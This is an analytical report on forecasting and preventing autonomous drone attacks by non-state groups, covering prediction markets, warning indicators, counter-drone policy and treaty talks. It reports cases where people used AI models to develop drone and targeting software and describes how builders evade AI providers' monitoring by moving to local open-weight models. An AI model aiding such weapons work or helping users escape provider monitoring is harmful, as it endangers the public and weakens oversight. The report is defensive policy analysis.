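The most relevant live question comes from a Metaculus user called Wombat, in *Will "slaughterbots" kill at least 50 people outside a military conflict by 2035?* The combined forecast was 68% in about November 2024, from 53 people. It stood at 80% in October 2025, according to a list beside an older question about weapons pledges, Anthony's *Of the top 10 AI companies* (2018), and at 75% in 2026, according to Founders Pledge's *What happens when war gets automated?*

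If the event were equally likely every year, these figures would imply a yearly chance of about 11% as of 2024, 16% as of 2025 and 15% as of 2026. The fall from 80% to 75% therefore mostly reflects the shorter time left.

A yearly chance of 15% looks too high for non-state groups building their own machines. Nobody has confirmed a death from such a system, and most drone attacks kill few people. But the question's title does not exclude a government that kills people outside a war, or criminals who buy a finished weapon. The estimate also depends heavily on the meaning of "slaughterbots". Founders Pledge, which funds work on these risks, calls them a regular feature of Ukraine's battlefields, and under that loose usage a drone with terminal guidance might count.

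Another forecast suggests that people were not using one consistent meaning. Metaculus' *When will a G-20 country field fully-autonomous … weapon systems?* (2025) has a median of May 2031, with a 25% chance of a date after July 2037. The figures were almost the same in October 2025, with a 25% chance of a date after June 2036. So when forecasters gave an 80% chance that slaughterbots would kill 50 people outside war by 2035, others gave less than a 75% chance that any G-20 country would have fielded fully autonomous weapons by then.

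The two forecasts can both be right if criminals or terrorists are likely to use such machines before the major armies do, but that is hard to believe after the strike on Zaporizhzhia. The forecasters more likely had different kinds of machine in mind. Different people also answered the two questions, and only 17 had answered the one about armies.

Manifold, a site where people trade mostly with play money, has a market with more precise rules, *Will we see the first lethal strike by generative AI before 2027?* It stood at 11% in March 2026, with only a handful of traders. A strike counts only if a generative model, the kind behind chatbots, identifies the target and starts the attack by itself. The rules exclude ordinary image recognition, so the drone in Zaporizhzhia would probably not count even if its software had chosen the target. The market could therefore resolve "no" even if autonomous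 weapons killed many people that year.

Its standard of proof is less strict. A statement from a national defence ministry is enough, and so are investigations by two major news organisations. The rules do not require anyone to recover the software, even though a ministry at war has reasons to accuse its enemy.

Manifold's *Will a fully autonomous military drone cost less than $1000 by 2028?* was at 66% in December 2025. It is about availability, so nobody has to have used the drone. The drone must work without a radio link and have an expected hit rate above 10% in combat, with no countermeasures except jamming. Despite the title, a person may choose the target in advance, so a drone that isn't an autonomous weapon can qualify. The person who wrote the question decides the result after giving traders two weeks to check a draft. The 66% is compatible with the 11% because the first is about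 a cheap product and the second is about a killing by one particular kind of software.

Official confirmation can be too demanding a test. The RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will the U.S. military acknowledge using an autonomously operated drone* (2021) used a sound Red Cross definition of an autonomous weapon, but it also required a statement from someone authorized to speak on the matter. Forecasters therefore had to predict both what the military would do and what it would admit. An administrator later voided the question.

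Few related questions have resolved. Metaculus' *Assassination by autonomous weapon by 2025?* stood at 38% when it closed, and Metaculus' *Will someone in the U.S. be killed by a drone*, which ran to the end of 2018, had a forecast of 15%. Both resolved no. If both forecasts were exactly right and the events were independent, there was still a 53% chance that neither event would happen, so these results are almost no evidence of whether forecasters exaggerate this danger. Forecasters were more clearly wrong on the old question about pledges. They expected about six of the ten companies to pledge not to develop lethal autonomous weapons, and two did.

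Participation is low partly by design. Kalshi, a regulated American exchange, says it doesn't list contracts on war, assassination or terrorism, according to Northeastern University. The rule is sensible, because someone planning an attack could bet on it. But it also means that forecasts on this subject come from small groups with little at stake.

More active forecasting questions may measure a different risk. Manifold's *Will an FPV drone be used in the commission of a crime* (2025) reached 84%, but it excluded war and counted drones flown by people. Including such a figure in a forecast of autonomous attacks would make them seem much closer than they are.

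Metaculus asks that its questions concern objective, well-defined facts. A question about the systems considered here should therefore name one milestone, define who counts as a non-state group, and require that software chose the target and that the builders used commodity components. It should also specify what evidence is needed, such as a flight record or recovered code that two independent teams have examined, and allow investigators time after the deadline to find it.

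Requiring confirmation can greatly lower the probability that a forecasting question resolves "yes". If an attack has a 30% chance of happening by a given date, and investigators would confirm 40% of such attacks, a question that requires confirmation has a 12% chance of resolving "yes". Forecasters should therefore give one probability for the event and another for its confirmation. If an attack has clearly happened but nobody can tell who or what chose the target, the question should resolve as "undetermined", because a "no" would make forecasts look too high when they might have been right.

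## Which signs would give early warning?

A forecast can be out of date within months if a company releases a better model or an armed group recruits an engineer, so forecasters need to decide in advance what would change their estimates. An indicator is something observable that raises or lowers the estimated likelihood of a coming milestone, and its lead time is the interval between the warning and the milestone. Of the eight candidate indicators assessed here, those that appear years ahead also appear in many places where no attack follows. The more specific ones tend to appear only weeks or months before an attack, or after it.

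### Forecasts that people keep revising

The US Defense Department and its intelligence agency commissioned two studies of this problem from the National Research Council, the research arm of the US National Academies. *Persistent Forecasting of Disruptive Technologies* (2010) argues that most technology forecasts go stale because forecasters finish them on a fixed date and miss every later signal. It recommends a persistent forecast, which people keep revising as new data arrive.

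Forecasters begin by backcasting, which means imagining the finished system and working backwards to the building blocks it would need. They set a threshold for each one. People or software then watch the relevant sources and raise an alert when something crosses a threshold. If nobody can observe a building block directly, they watch a proxy, such as the price of its ingredients. The National Research Council expects that if the list of building blocks is fairly complete and current, any remaining surprise will be mostly about timing.

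The second National Research Council study adds that the most disruptive technologies will probably come from unexpected uses of things that already exist. Its examples include the roadside bombs of the Iraq war, which specialists who follow only advanced research could easily have missed. Watching for such uses is sound advice but hard to follow. The first study's example of a potentially disruptive defence technology was the autonomous combat vehicle, rather than a consumer drone like the DJI Phantom, which went on sale as a camera three years later.

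Neither study shows that persistent forecasting works. The sponsor had already paid for one such system, X2, but it had not yet produced enough data to assess. The recommended sources are also very broad, including patents, blogs and song lyrics. The National Research Council estimated that looking for pairs of related items among a million takes about a trillion comparisons, and some pairs would match by chance. The components of a dangerous autonomous system are already known, so a short list of signs is more practical.

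### How much a sign should change an estimate

Suppose the chance of a first harmful use in the coming year is 10%. A certain sign appears before 80% of such events, but also in 20% of quiet years. (All these numbers are invented.) In 100 comparable years there would be 10 events, 8 of them preceded by the sign, and 90 quiet years, 18 of which had the sign too. The sign therefore appears in 26 years, and an event follows in 8 of them:

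(0.10 × 0.80) / (0.10 × 0.80 + 0.90 × 0.20) = 31%

The sign triples the estimated chance of an event, but more than two-thirds of its alarms are false. A second sign with the same record raises the chance to 64% if the two are independent within event years and within quiet years, so that seeing one makes the other no more likely.

However, signs often share a cause, and then the second adds less evidence. Suppose that after the first sign appears, the second follows in 90% of event years but also in 60% of quiet years. Seeing both then raises the chance of an event only to 40%.

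| What the forecaster observes | Chance of an event |
|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 10% |
| One sign | 31% |
| Two independent signs | 64% |
| Two signs that partly share a cause | 40% |
| Two signs that always appear together | 31% |
| The one sign being watched fails to appear | 3% |

The National Research Council describes a weak signal as an early warning that typically becomes stronger when combined with other signals. Those signals strengthen it only to the extent that they contain new information, so ten news stories about the same arrest count as one signal.

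Reducing false alarms usually helps more than catching every event. Seeing the sign would raise the chance of an event to 36% if it appeared before all events instead of 80%, but to 47% if it appeared in 10% of quiet years instead of 20%. It is therefore most useful to ask how often an indicator would appear in a year when nothing happens.

Nobody can yet measure these rates for non-state autonomous weapons, because there are no confirmed attacks to count. Forecasters have to use rates from piloted drones or guess. Writing the guesses down at least lets other people challenge them, and it prevents a forecaster from deciding after a striking news story that it was the expected warning sign.

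### Eight candidate indicators

The lead times below are rough judgements, based on the drone record and on the few cases known from 2024 to 2026.

| Indicator | Milestone it precedes | Who can observe it | Likely lead time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last failing sub-task in a benchmark | Working demonstration | Testing groups and their readers | Several months to two years |
| Open-weight lag | Working demonstration by groups that can't use closed models | Anyone who runs the tests | 4–10 months |
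| Price of a sufficient system | Repeated use and spread | Anyone, though local prices are harder to learn | Years |
| Open release of a ready-integrated package | First harmful use and spread | Anyone who follows new software and products | Months to years |
| Misuse seen by an AI provider | Working demonstration | The provider, then whoever it tells | Weeks to months |
| Trained people leaving war zones | First harmful use and repeated use | Intelligence services, border police, UN panels | Weeks to a year |
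| Recovered hardware | Spread, and occasionally first harmful use | Armies, police, weapons tracers | Up to two years before spread |
| Disrupted plots | First harmful use | Police and courts | Unpredictable |

### Signs that the parts are ready

The last failing sub-task has already given one useful warning, when mapping was the only one keeping models from passing the Drone-Bench surveillance test. Reading a model's work can also reveal progress that doesn't show up in pass-or-fail results. Anthropic and Andon Labs' *Project Pilot* describes how Claude Fable 5 worked out the tilt of the drone's camera to within four degrees by analysing the grout lines on a floor. In another run, it built a rough copy of the test environment to find its own mistakes before submitting anything.

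A model has now passed the test, so the test provides little further warning and forecasters need a harder one. False alarms are likely when a test is easier than the real task. There is no warning if a builder bypasses the sub-task that models fail, for instance by having a person draw the map.

The open-weight lag helps to estimate when people could do the same work on their own machines, but a single figure for it can mislead because the gap between open and closed models varies by task. Anthropic also tested models on finding people, a separate part of an attack from flying to them. Using the text of a week's social media posts, the open-weight Kimi K3 placed users a median of 26 kilometres from home, close to the best closed model's 20. Using photographs, its median error was 385 kilometres, against 37 for the best. A forecaster should therefore track the gap for whichever ability is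 still missing.

Scores on public benchmark questions can overstate the abilities of open models, which can cause a false alarm. The Yemeni and Russian teams used a closed model, so assuming that armed groups must wait for open ones risks the opposite error, a missed warning.

Price is the easiest indicator to watch, but for small drones it can give little further warning. OODA Loop put the price of the drone in the surveillance test at about $100, so further cuts would hardly change who can afford one. Price is informative when it is what holds people back. The second National Research Council study gives the example of a car designer who expects electric motors to become viable once the cost of storing energy falls below a certain level.

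The cost to track for an autonomous system is the total cost of building a working one, including engineers' time and the drones lost in testing. Suppose a project needs $5,000 of parts and two engineers for a year at $30,000 each. Halving the price of the parts cuts the $65,000 total by less than 4%, while halving the engineers' time cuts it by 46%. Coding agents could therefore make such a project much cheaper even if the price of parts stayed the same.

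A stronger sign would be a ready-integrated package, such as a product or documented program that lets an ordinary drone search an area and follow what it finds, with no engineering by the user. Few releases would qualify, because most research code works only for the people who wrote it. Forecasters can check whether outsiders get the package running on their own machines, and how long that takes. The great majority of users will be farmers, rescuers and hobbyists, so the release shows what has become possible but gives almost no evidence of who intends harm.

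The package may also spread without a public release. In its September threat report, Anthropic describes a Russian espionage group that stole a complete software development kit for a drone vision system. A criminal group could also steal such a kit or buy a stolen copy, and people who monitor public code libraries would not detect it.

Forecasters should also watch for barriers being removed. DJI makes about 70% of the world's consumer drones. *The ungoverned sky* (Paterson and Khalil, 2026), a policy brief for Australia's Lowy Institute, reports that in November 2025 DJI announced an end to the software limits that had stopped its drones from flying in restricted areas. Users now get a warning instead. This is only a modest sign, because determined users could already disable the limits.

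### What AI companies can see, and when they go blind

An AI company can observe a weapons project while people are still writing the software, long before there is any wreckage. Anthropic's September report describes six cases of conventional weapons work, three in China, two in Russia and one in Yemen. It was the company's first threat report to cover this category, and its previous threat report came out in November 2025.

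The rise from no cases to six does not prove that more people were trying. Internazionale's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026) reports one explanation from an interview with Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, who said that models a year earlier would have been worse at improving drone or missile software. Better models attract more such users, but Claude also had more users of every kind, and investigators may have looked harder. Case counts would be easier to interpret if companies also published how many accounts they had reviewed and whether their detection methods had changed.

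The lead time is short, especially for outsiders. The Russian drone team opened its accounts between late 2025 and early 2026 but began the swarm project only in mid-May, and nothing about the accounts would have revealed the project before then. The public learned of it in September, about four months after it began. Anthropic could warn governments and other companies sooner.

Monitoring depends on requests passing through the provider's computers. When someone runs an open-weight model on a private machine, the requests never leave that machine, and the developer usually can't tell who has a copy of the model.

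Several cases in the report show users partway through moving their work onto their own systems. A consultant in Mali used Claude to build a mass surveillance platform for the state intelligence service, but the platform ran on local models, so banning the consultant did not shut it down. A Chinese defence researcher connected targeting software to a model on an internal network while still using Claude for other work. The Yemeni rocket cell had built simulation tools that worked offline. A request for help moving a suspicious project onto local machines may be the last a provider sees of that project, and could deserve more attention than an ordinary violation.

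The invented example shows how much this blind spot weakens monitoring. Suppose half of all builders move to their own machines, so that provider monitoring detects 40% of events in advance instead of 80%, with as many false alarms as before. A detection then raises the chance of an event from 10% to 18% instead of 31%. If monitoring detects nothing, the chance falls to about 8% instead of 3%.

The half who leave are also unlikely to be a random sample. Cautious and skilled users have the most reason to leave and can do so most easily, so providers would be left monitoring the careless ones. A fall in reported cases in 2027, while open models improve, may therefore mean either that fewer people are trying or that the competent ones have moved where nobody can monitor them.

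### People, wreckage and foiled plots

Experienced people can improve an armed group's drone attacks within weeks, as the Islamic State's trainers apparently did around Lake Chad in late 2024. A warning based on the trainers' arrival would have left almost no time to act.

The skills of people leaving a war zone are a more informative sign than their number. Many are good drone pilots, but far fewer are engineers who have made a drone's software work under fire. A group that gains pilots may have less reason to replace them with software, so their arrival could make a piloted attack more likely and an autonomous one less likely. False alarms are common because most veterans go home and harm nobody. There may also be no travel to detect if an expert teaches by video call or the group receives only the software.

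Paterson and Khalil found extremists with military backgrounds openly discussing the advantages of cheap 3D-printed drones and citing innovations in Ukraine. Such talk is easy to collect but shows only interest. A request for someone who can train a vision model would be rarer but a much stronger warning sign.

Hardware is usually recovered too late to warn of a first attack, but unreliable weapons can give earlier warning because they crash before they succeed. Some wrecks of drones resembling the one that killed three people in Zaporizhzhia came from earlier attacks. If investigators had understood the code in those wrecks, they could have warned of the design before anyone died. They would still have found it hard to prove that software, not a person, had picked a target.

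Recovered hardware is better evidence of spread. If wrecks from two groups with no known connection contain the same unusual program, a common supplier, teacher or public release must link the groups. In most places, hobby drones came into routine use a year or two after the first attack. Prompt analysis of the first few wrecks could therefore leave some time before the weapon becomes common, if somebody recovers one with its computer intact.

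Disrupted plots reveal intent, which no benchmark or price can do. The Lowy brief, part of a project that the Australian Federal Police funds, says that violent plots involving drones have increased sharply over the past five years. Half of the dozen or so domestic cases it dates fall between 2023 and 2025:

- In 2023, British police arrested a doctoral student who was using a 3D printer to build attack drones for the Islamic State.
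- In 2024, US authorities stopped a planned drone attack on a Pride parade in Phoenix and another on an electricity substation in Nashville. Someone also used a drone for reconnaissance before one of that year's two assassination attempts on Donald Trump.
- In October 2025, Belgian authorities foiled a jihadist plot to attack elected officials with a drone, and a month later police in Queensland, Australia, arrested seven people who had explosives and an armed drone.

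This pattern is good evidence that domestic extremists now think of drones as weapons. It is weaker evidence of how fast the danger is growing, because drone ownership and police scrutiny have also increased. Paterson and Khalil describe none of these drones as choosing its own target. They also judge that AI-based navigation needs advanced coding, testing facilities and specialist knowledge, whereas almost anyone can use 3D printing. Coding agents have made the coding easier, so the British case, in which a plotter with engineering training was building the drone himself, is the closest to what a forecaster of autonomous weapons should look for.

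Unexplained drone flights are the least reliable of Lowy's warning signs. Drones intruded over two dozen US nuclear sites at least 57 times between 2015 and 2019. In 2024 they intruded about 350 times at 100 US military installations, and investigators could not identify the operators after weeks of work. Some of the operators may have been scouting, but if such flights happen every year whether or not an attack follows, another hundred should hardly change the forecast. An arrest that identified a few operators would be more useful to forecasters than a much larger count of flights.

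Some signs should lower the estimate of risk, and a list that leaves them out can only raise it. Ruberry (2026), in *Experts warn of new terrorism threats from AI, drones*, reports that analysts think the global jihadist movement is fractured and can no longer mount operations as sophisticated as the September 11 attacks, although they see equally dangerous threats from new technology. An organisation that has lost its engineers, money and territory is less likely to build an autonomous weapon, whatever models it can download.

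### Scale, speed and range

An analysis from the Combating Terrorism Center sorts the drone advances of the war in Ukraine by scale, speed and range. Scale covers how many drones a side can make and how many it can launch together. Speed includes how fast a drone flies and how quickly its operators or software can turn an observation into an attack. Range is how far a drone can travel and how far away someone can be and still control it. Falling costs and greater ease of use affect all three, and extremist groups benefit when several improve at once.

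The framework is useful here because autonomy would show up in particular parts of it. One person could launch many drones at once, decisions would take less time, and a drone could act beyond the reach of any control link. Other advances can look similar:

| Change in a group's attacks | Could show autonomy because | Other explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Scale: many more drones at once | A few people may be launching all of them | More pilots, or drones on preset courses |
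| Speed: less time between sighting and attack | Software may be choosing the target | Better communication, or faster drones |
| Range: attacks beyond the reach of a control link | Nobody could have steered the drone | Preset coordinates, if the target was fixed |
| Attacks continue under heavy jamming | The drone may not need an operator | A fibre-optic cable, or terminal guidance |

Distance by itself is a poor sign of autonomy, because a drone that reaches a distant building may only have followed coordinates. A drone that finds a moving vehicle far beyond radio contact is harder to explain without autonomy. Jamming is also an ambiguous sign. It gives a group a reason to want autonomy, but Russia first responded to it in part with drones that trail a fibre-optic cable, which a radio jammer can't cut off. A group that adopts cables has solved the same problem without new software, so forecasters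 should lower their estimate of how likely it is to adopt autonomy.

The Center's analysis describes terrorist drone use as long stable periods broken by bursts of change. It classifies 2018 to 2024 as a plateau and predicts that the war in Ukraine will end it. The plateau was in terrorist groups' methods, which mostly followed the Islamic State's, but attacks in Mexico and Myanmar rose steeply during those years. Methods and the number of attacks need separate indicators, since a group can attack ten times as often with the same kind of drone, or change its method in a single attack.

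### Would these signs have caught the hobby drone?

Forecasters can compare each of the eight indicators with its nearest equivalent in the years before 2016, which preceded the 2017 surge in drone attacks.

| Indicator | Nearest equivalent | Did it appear before 2016? |
|---|---|---|
| Last failing sub-task | A cheap drone that a beginner could fly steadily | Yes, in 2013 |
| Open-weight lag | None that is close | Not applicable |
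| Price of a sufficient system | Price of a ready-to-fly camera drone | Yes, around 2013 |
| Ready-integrated package | DJI's Phantom | Yes, in 2013 |
| Misuse seen by a provider | Sellers noticing suspicious orders | No known public warning |
| Movement of trained people | Foreign volunteers reaching Syria and Iraq | Yes, but it pointed to many dangers |
| Recovered hardware | A Hezbollah drone carrying explosives, shot down in 2006 | Yes, but a state had supplied the aircraft |
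| Disrupted plots | A plan to attack the Pentagon and the US Capitol, 2011 | Yes, but in a different country |

Six of the eight signs appeared, but three of them (the previously missing part, the lower price and the finished product) arrived together with the Phantom and should count as one. With the invented rates used earlier, a forecaster who treated the three as independent would have raised the probability from 10% to 88%, when a single sign justified 31%. The forecaster would then have kept giving false warnings for years in dozens of countries that had no drone attacks.

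The other signs pointed to the wrong people or places, and none pointed to Mosul. Hezbollah's aircraft suggested that a group needed a state sponsor. The American plotter, Rezwan Ferdaus, wanted to help al-Qaeda strike Washington. Long before him, Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult behind the 1995 Tokyo subway attack, had looked into a remote-controlled helicopter. Anyone who took such plots as a sign of imminent attacks would have been wrong for well over a decade.

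The comparison also benefits from hindsight, since the Phantom is easy to recognise now as the crucial product. The second National Research Council study notes that after a surprise attack people usually find that useful information existed beforehand, and it attributes the surprise to fragmented information, bias and failure to ask the right question. This explanation is partly fair, but the information available beforehand would also have included warnings about many attacks that never came.

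The most specific warning before 2016 was the Islamic State's 2014 footage of a Syrian air base, which is not among the eight. It showed that the group had working drones, people who could fly them and a military use for them. Within about two years, the group was arming drones. Several African groups later moved from reconnaissance to armed drones too, though al-Shabaab shows that reconnaissance can go on for years without leading to an armed drone attack.

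A ninth indicator is therefore harmless or partial use by the group itself. For autonomous weapons, this might mean flying camera drones without a pilot or starting to use terminal guidance. Either would show that the group had got software working on a real aircraft in its own conditions, which no benchmark can show. Groups often publish footage of such flights because they want recruits and rivals to see it.

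## What could governments and developers do with a warning?

The most specific warnings come weeks or months before an attack, while most laws take years to write and enforce. A government that starts drafting only after a warning will usually be too late, so it has to do the slow work in advance and keep the quick steps ready. The times in the table come from recent cases where they exist and are otherwise rough judgements.

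| Response | Time to put in place | What it mainly affects | Cost to legitimate users | How it reaches an armed group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Registration and remote identification | Up to five years | Vehicles; first harmful use | Paperwork and some loss of privacy | Indirectly, through makers and owners |
| Counter-drone powers and equipment | Seven months to several years | First and repeated use | Interference, falling drones, grounded flights | Directly |
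| Purchase checks | A year or more | Vehicles; repeated use | Delays and refused orders | Indirectly, through sellers |
| Export controls on parts | Months to write, years to enforce | Onboard computers and vehicles; repeated use and spread | Higher prices and shortages | Indirectly, through sellers and customs |
| Care in releasing robotics software | Days for one release, years for shared rules | Integration; demonstration and spread | Slower research | Indirectly, through researchers |
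| AI providers' classifiers and bans | Days to months | Software that joins the parts; demonstration | Refusals of ordinary engineering requests | Directly, but only on the provider's own service |
| International rules | Late 2028 at the earliest | Weapons that states make and sell; spread | Very little | Indirectly, through governments |

Five of the seven measures put duties on people who mostly don't want to hurt anyone. These measures restrain an armed group only if it depends on those people and they comply.

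### Identifying drones and stopping them

Remote identification means that a drone broadcasts its identity and position by radio as it flies. Paterson and Khalil report that the United States requires this for most registered drones and that Japan requires it for drones over 100 grams. The EU made it mandatory for many drones in 2024, five years after its regulation on built-in safety features. *Réglementation européenne* (Fred, 2026), an article on the French drone site Helicomicro, describes proposals for new EU requirements on drones over 100 grams.

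The main benefit is that an unidentified drone stands out. Suppose 1,000 drones fly near a power station in a year and one is hostile. If 95% of the harmless ones broadcast their identity and the hostile one doesn't, guards have about 51 unidentified drones to assess instead of 1,000. The chance that any one of them is hostile rises from 0.1% to about 2%. That helps a lot with sorting, but 2% is still far too low to justify shooting down every unidentified drone.

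Paterson and Khalil want the major markets to agree on common standards for identification and for geofencing, the software limits that keep drones out of restricted areas. Customs officers would treat drones without these features as contraband, and governments would test the features themselves instead of trusting manufacturers. Without common standards, they argue, makers will design for the least strict market and sell into the others online. DJI's decision to drop its flight limits supports their argument. But in December 2025 the United States put DJI on a list that bars sales of its new products, which leaves the country with less leverage over the company. The ban may also hurt American police and rescue crews who rely on DJI drones.

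Counter-drone powers let police detect, jam, seize or destroy a drone. Britain expanded police powers in 2021, after drones disrupted Gatwick Airport in 2018. The United States passed the Safer Skies Act in December 2025, giving state and local police authority to protect certain sites from drones. About seven months later, the communications regulator waived its usual approval rules so that those forces could buy and use counter-drone equipment (sUAS News, *FCC Takes Quick Action to Support Implementation of SAFER SKIES Act*, 2026). Germany's lower house voted in July to let the federal police stop drones by jamming or physical force, but the upper house still had to approve the law (InternetUA, *У Німеччині розширили повноваження поліції, зокрема для протидії дронам*, 2026).

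Governments can take longer to buy equipment than to pass the law. The Brussels Times' *EU boosts counter-drone efforts with €130m funding injection* (2026) puts EU home affairs funding for surveillance and counter-drone technology at more than half a billion euros, but a leaked report predicts that only a third of the EU's counter-drone programmes will deliver by 2030, according to Euronews' *Only one in three EU counter-drone systems on track, report warns* (2026).

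Some of the counter-drone equipment governments are buying may also fail against autonomous drones. Prokerala's *US seeks new powers to stop drone threats* (2026) reports that Markwayne Mullin, the US homeland security secretary, asked for wider powers. He told Congress in June that existing technology could handle hobbyist drones, but that drones steered through a fibre-optic cable could only be brought down physically. An autonomous drone has no control link to jam either. Physical interception is riskier over a crowd. Each system also covers only a small area, so a city can protect a stadium for an evening but not every school and shopping street all year.

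Paterson and Khalil's first recommendation, a national counter-drone unit in each country, seems the most worthwhile of their three. The unit would bring together police, aviation regulators and intelligence services, test equipment in civilian surroundings, and share results with other countries. It would place almost no burden on hobbyists and could start work before any warning. Testing defences against drones that need no radio link would be a useful early task.

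### Controlling the machines and their parts

Russell argued in *Why we need to regulate non-state use of arms* (2022) that governments must limit the machines because there is no practical way to stop the code for autonomous weapons from spreading. He wanted states to agree on rules before armed groups could convert civilian products into weapons in large numbers. Drone makers would verify their customers' identities and build in geofencing and a hardware switch that disables the drone. Intelligence services would look for people stockpiling parts or setting up assembly lines. He modeled these measures on the rules that limit how much uranium a person can hold and those that keep industrial chemicals out of weapons.

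Russell conceded that there was no obvious way to stop someone from making a few autonomous weapons, but he thought these were not very different from a few piloted ones. He was concerned about swarms that could kill tens of thousands of people or more. His argument is therefore strongest for the least likely kind of attack, since no non-state group has come near that scale.

It is also hard to decide how many drones should trigger a check. The raid on Meiktila in Myanmar used 24, while Russell mentions corporate displays with more than 3,000. A limit low enough to cover the raid would also cover many film companies and large farms.

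Checking each buyer's identity avoids the problem of quantity, but the seller still has to rely on what the buyer says. Anthropic describes a Russian procurement manager who used Claude to draft orders for goods with civilian and military uses, and whose emails hid who the final users were. Each request looked mundane on its own. Checks might work better against a small group, since this buyer had professional experience and was probably serving state customers. But purchase checks have attracted little support. Paterson and Khalil, writing four years after Russell, don't recommend them.

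Simmons-Edler and colleagues doubt that controlling hardware would work at all. They compare the onboard computer of an advanced military drone, which performs 100 trillion operations a second, with the 2023 US export threshold of 4,800 trillion. The threshold would have to fall by a factor of 48 to cover that computer, and would then also cover those in ordinary civilian robots. The drone that hit Zaporizhzhia in July 2026 suggests their doubts are still justified, since it carried an Nvidia computer that the company doesn't sell in Russia.

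They think restricting expertise would be just as futile, and could backfire. In the early Cold War, the United States expelled the rocket scientist Qian Xuesen, who later became the father of China's rocket programme. They would rather protect trained weapons models and the military data needed to build them. But the Russian freelance team trained its vision model on combat footage scraped from the internet, so protecting military data would not have kept that footage from the team.

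Russell and Simmons-Edler et al. agree that the software will spread, and their views on hardware controls conflict less than they seem to. The case against such controls is strongest for small chips and for states, which can make chips or buy them through intermediaries, whereas Russell's proposal concerns complete drones in large numbers. The rise in drone prices in Myanmar shows that losing a supply route can hurt an armed group, so pressure on one group's suppliers is more promising than a worldwide control on parts. It also affects far fewer legitimate buyers, although Myanmar's farmers presumably faced the same higher prices.

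Paterson and Khalil's remaining recommendation is that countries share a database of prohibited designs for 3D-printed drone parts, which file-sharing sites and printer makers could use to block uploads and printing. Such systems already exist for printed guns. The database would have to be narrow, since most printed drone parts serve hobbyists and businesses. It would do little to limit autonomy, which depends on software.

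### Controlling software

Righetti and Boulanin agree with Simmons-Edler and colleagues that shutting down open research would be a mistake, but they think robotics researchers can do more than leave everything open. Their roadmap has four parts, which would take very different amounts of time.

| Part of the roadmap | What people can do soon | What takes years |
|---|---|---|
| Education | Add misuse to existing robotics courses | Train a generation of engineers |
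| Risk assessment | Offer awards; ask about misuse when supervising students | Make assessment a condition of funding or publication |
| Moderated release | Hold back one dangerous detail or package | Agree on risk categories and on who screens the work |
| Red lines | Forbid weapons use in a licence | Agree across the field on what is off limits |

Moderated release is the measure most closely connected to a warning. A developer can publish in stages and watch for misuse, release a less capable version, or give access only to people who identify themselves and state their purpose. Companies that make synthetic genes already ask customers for this information. Righetti and Boulanin accept that the rules would need to be clear enough to stop laboratories or governments from using them as an excuse for secrecy.

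Licences are weaker because a group planning to kill people is unlikely to be deterred by a breach of contract. They do let a developer cut off updates, blacklist a user or sue, and their terms apply in every country. Russell suggests that professional societies prohibit members from writing software that can choose to kill humans, but this has the same limit. Either measure could still matter if the work depends on a freelancer who wants to protect their career.

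Righetti and Boulanin also suggest that the field keep a record of real cases of misuse. Keeping one would cost almost nothing, and forecasters need the data.

AI providers can act fastest. Anthropic had new weapons classifiers running within a year of a threat report that contained no conventional weapons cases. When people it bans also use other companies' services, it tells those companies. A classifier that blocks too many harmless requests would most likely hurt civilian drone engineers, but the company can adjust it quickly, whereas a bad law may take years to repeal.

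### The treaty talks

States have discussed autonomous weapons under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) since 2014. In 2023 they told a group of government experts to draw up elements of a possible agreement. By September 2025, 42 countries considered the group's draft a good enough basis for negotiations, and a year later more than 70 did, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026).

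In October 2026 Elmer Schialer, a Peruvian ambassador, proposed completing a draft treaty by 2028. The same month, 163 countries voted for a UN resolution. Løvold (2026) takes this as a sign of broad support for international controls in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*.

The CCW's review conference, which ended on November 21, did not adopt Schialer's plan. The convention works by consensus, so any of its 128 member states can block a decision. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes the last night, partly from what delegates told him. At about two in the morning, the text on the screen was a mandate to "negotiate" an instrument with prohibitions and restrictions. Russia reportedly objected to both phrases. By half past three, "negotiate" had become "elaborate", and the mention of prohibitions and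 restrictions was gone.

Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that the expert group has 2027 and 2028 to produce a text, and that states will decide only afterwards whether to make it binding. The United States wanted voluntary norms, and Russia argued that existing humanitarian law already covers these weapons. The Swiss foreign ministry called the result a "significant step forward", while the Red Cross regretted that it included no clear mandate to negotiate binding rules. A forecaster should assume that no binding CCW rules will exist before the end of 2028, and that Russia or the United States could still prevent them after that. A group of willing states could write a treaty elsewhere, but the countries that objected in Geneva would probably not join it.

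Even a binding treaty would affect armed groups mainly through governments, which would have to write it into criminal law and police their own arms makers. Russell argues for a treaty on the grounds that restricting civilian drones has little point if a group can buy a finished autonomous weapon from a manufacturer. That is a good reason to want one, but his example of the Kargu-2 in Libya supports it poorly, because the forces thought to have used the weapon belonged to the recognised government. A treaty would do less about weapons that groups build from commodity components.

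### Tying a warning to a prepared action

A standing plan specifies which event triggers which action, so officials don't have to argue about either during an alarm. Righetti and Boulanin offer a simple model for research releases. A reviewer scores the likelihood and severity of misuse from 1 to 3 each, then multiplies the two scores. The result determines whether to release the work, reduce the risk or withhold the work.

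The example they give also shows what can go wrong. A score of 3 counts as medium in the grid but low in the key, and a score of 6 falls into two bands of the key. An unlikely disaster also scores the same as a likely nuisance. A plan for drone attacks needs boundaries that nobody can dispute, so observable events make better triggers than scores. One possible version has four levels:

| Level | Trigger | Prepared action | When it ends |
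|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A closed AI model passes a test that resembles the missing job | Providers extend their classifiers; code-sharing sites limit access to new packages that do the job; police test their defences | After a year, unless renewed |
| 2 | A downloadable model passes the same test, or someone publishes a package that works on strangers' machines | Police protect the largest public events with physical defences | After six months, unless renewed |
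| 3 | A particular group flies such a drone, or a provider finds it building one | Providers ban the accounts and alert others; customs officers watch the group's suppliers | When the group loses the ability, or the report proves wrong |
| 4 | Investigators confirm an attack | Governments share the recovered code; the affected region limits drone sales | On a date fixed in advance |

The limits on new packages belong at level 1 because nobody can recall software once it is public. Sales limits come last because they hurt the largest number of legitimate users. Every level has a defined end because officials rarely volunteer to cancel a precaution when they could be blamed for what happens afterward.

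By these triggers, the world has been at level 1 since September 2026, when GPT-6 Astra passed the indoor surveillance test. If open-weight models lag by their usual interval, level 2 will follow between January and July 2027. The United States took about seven months just to get from its new law to the waivers for police equipment, so a country that starts now may not be ready by then.

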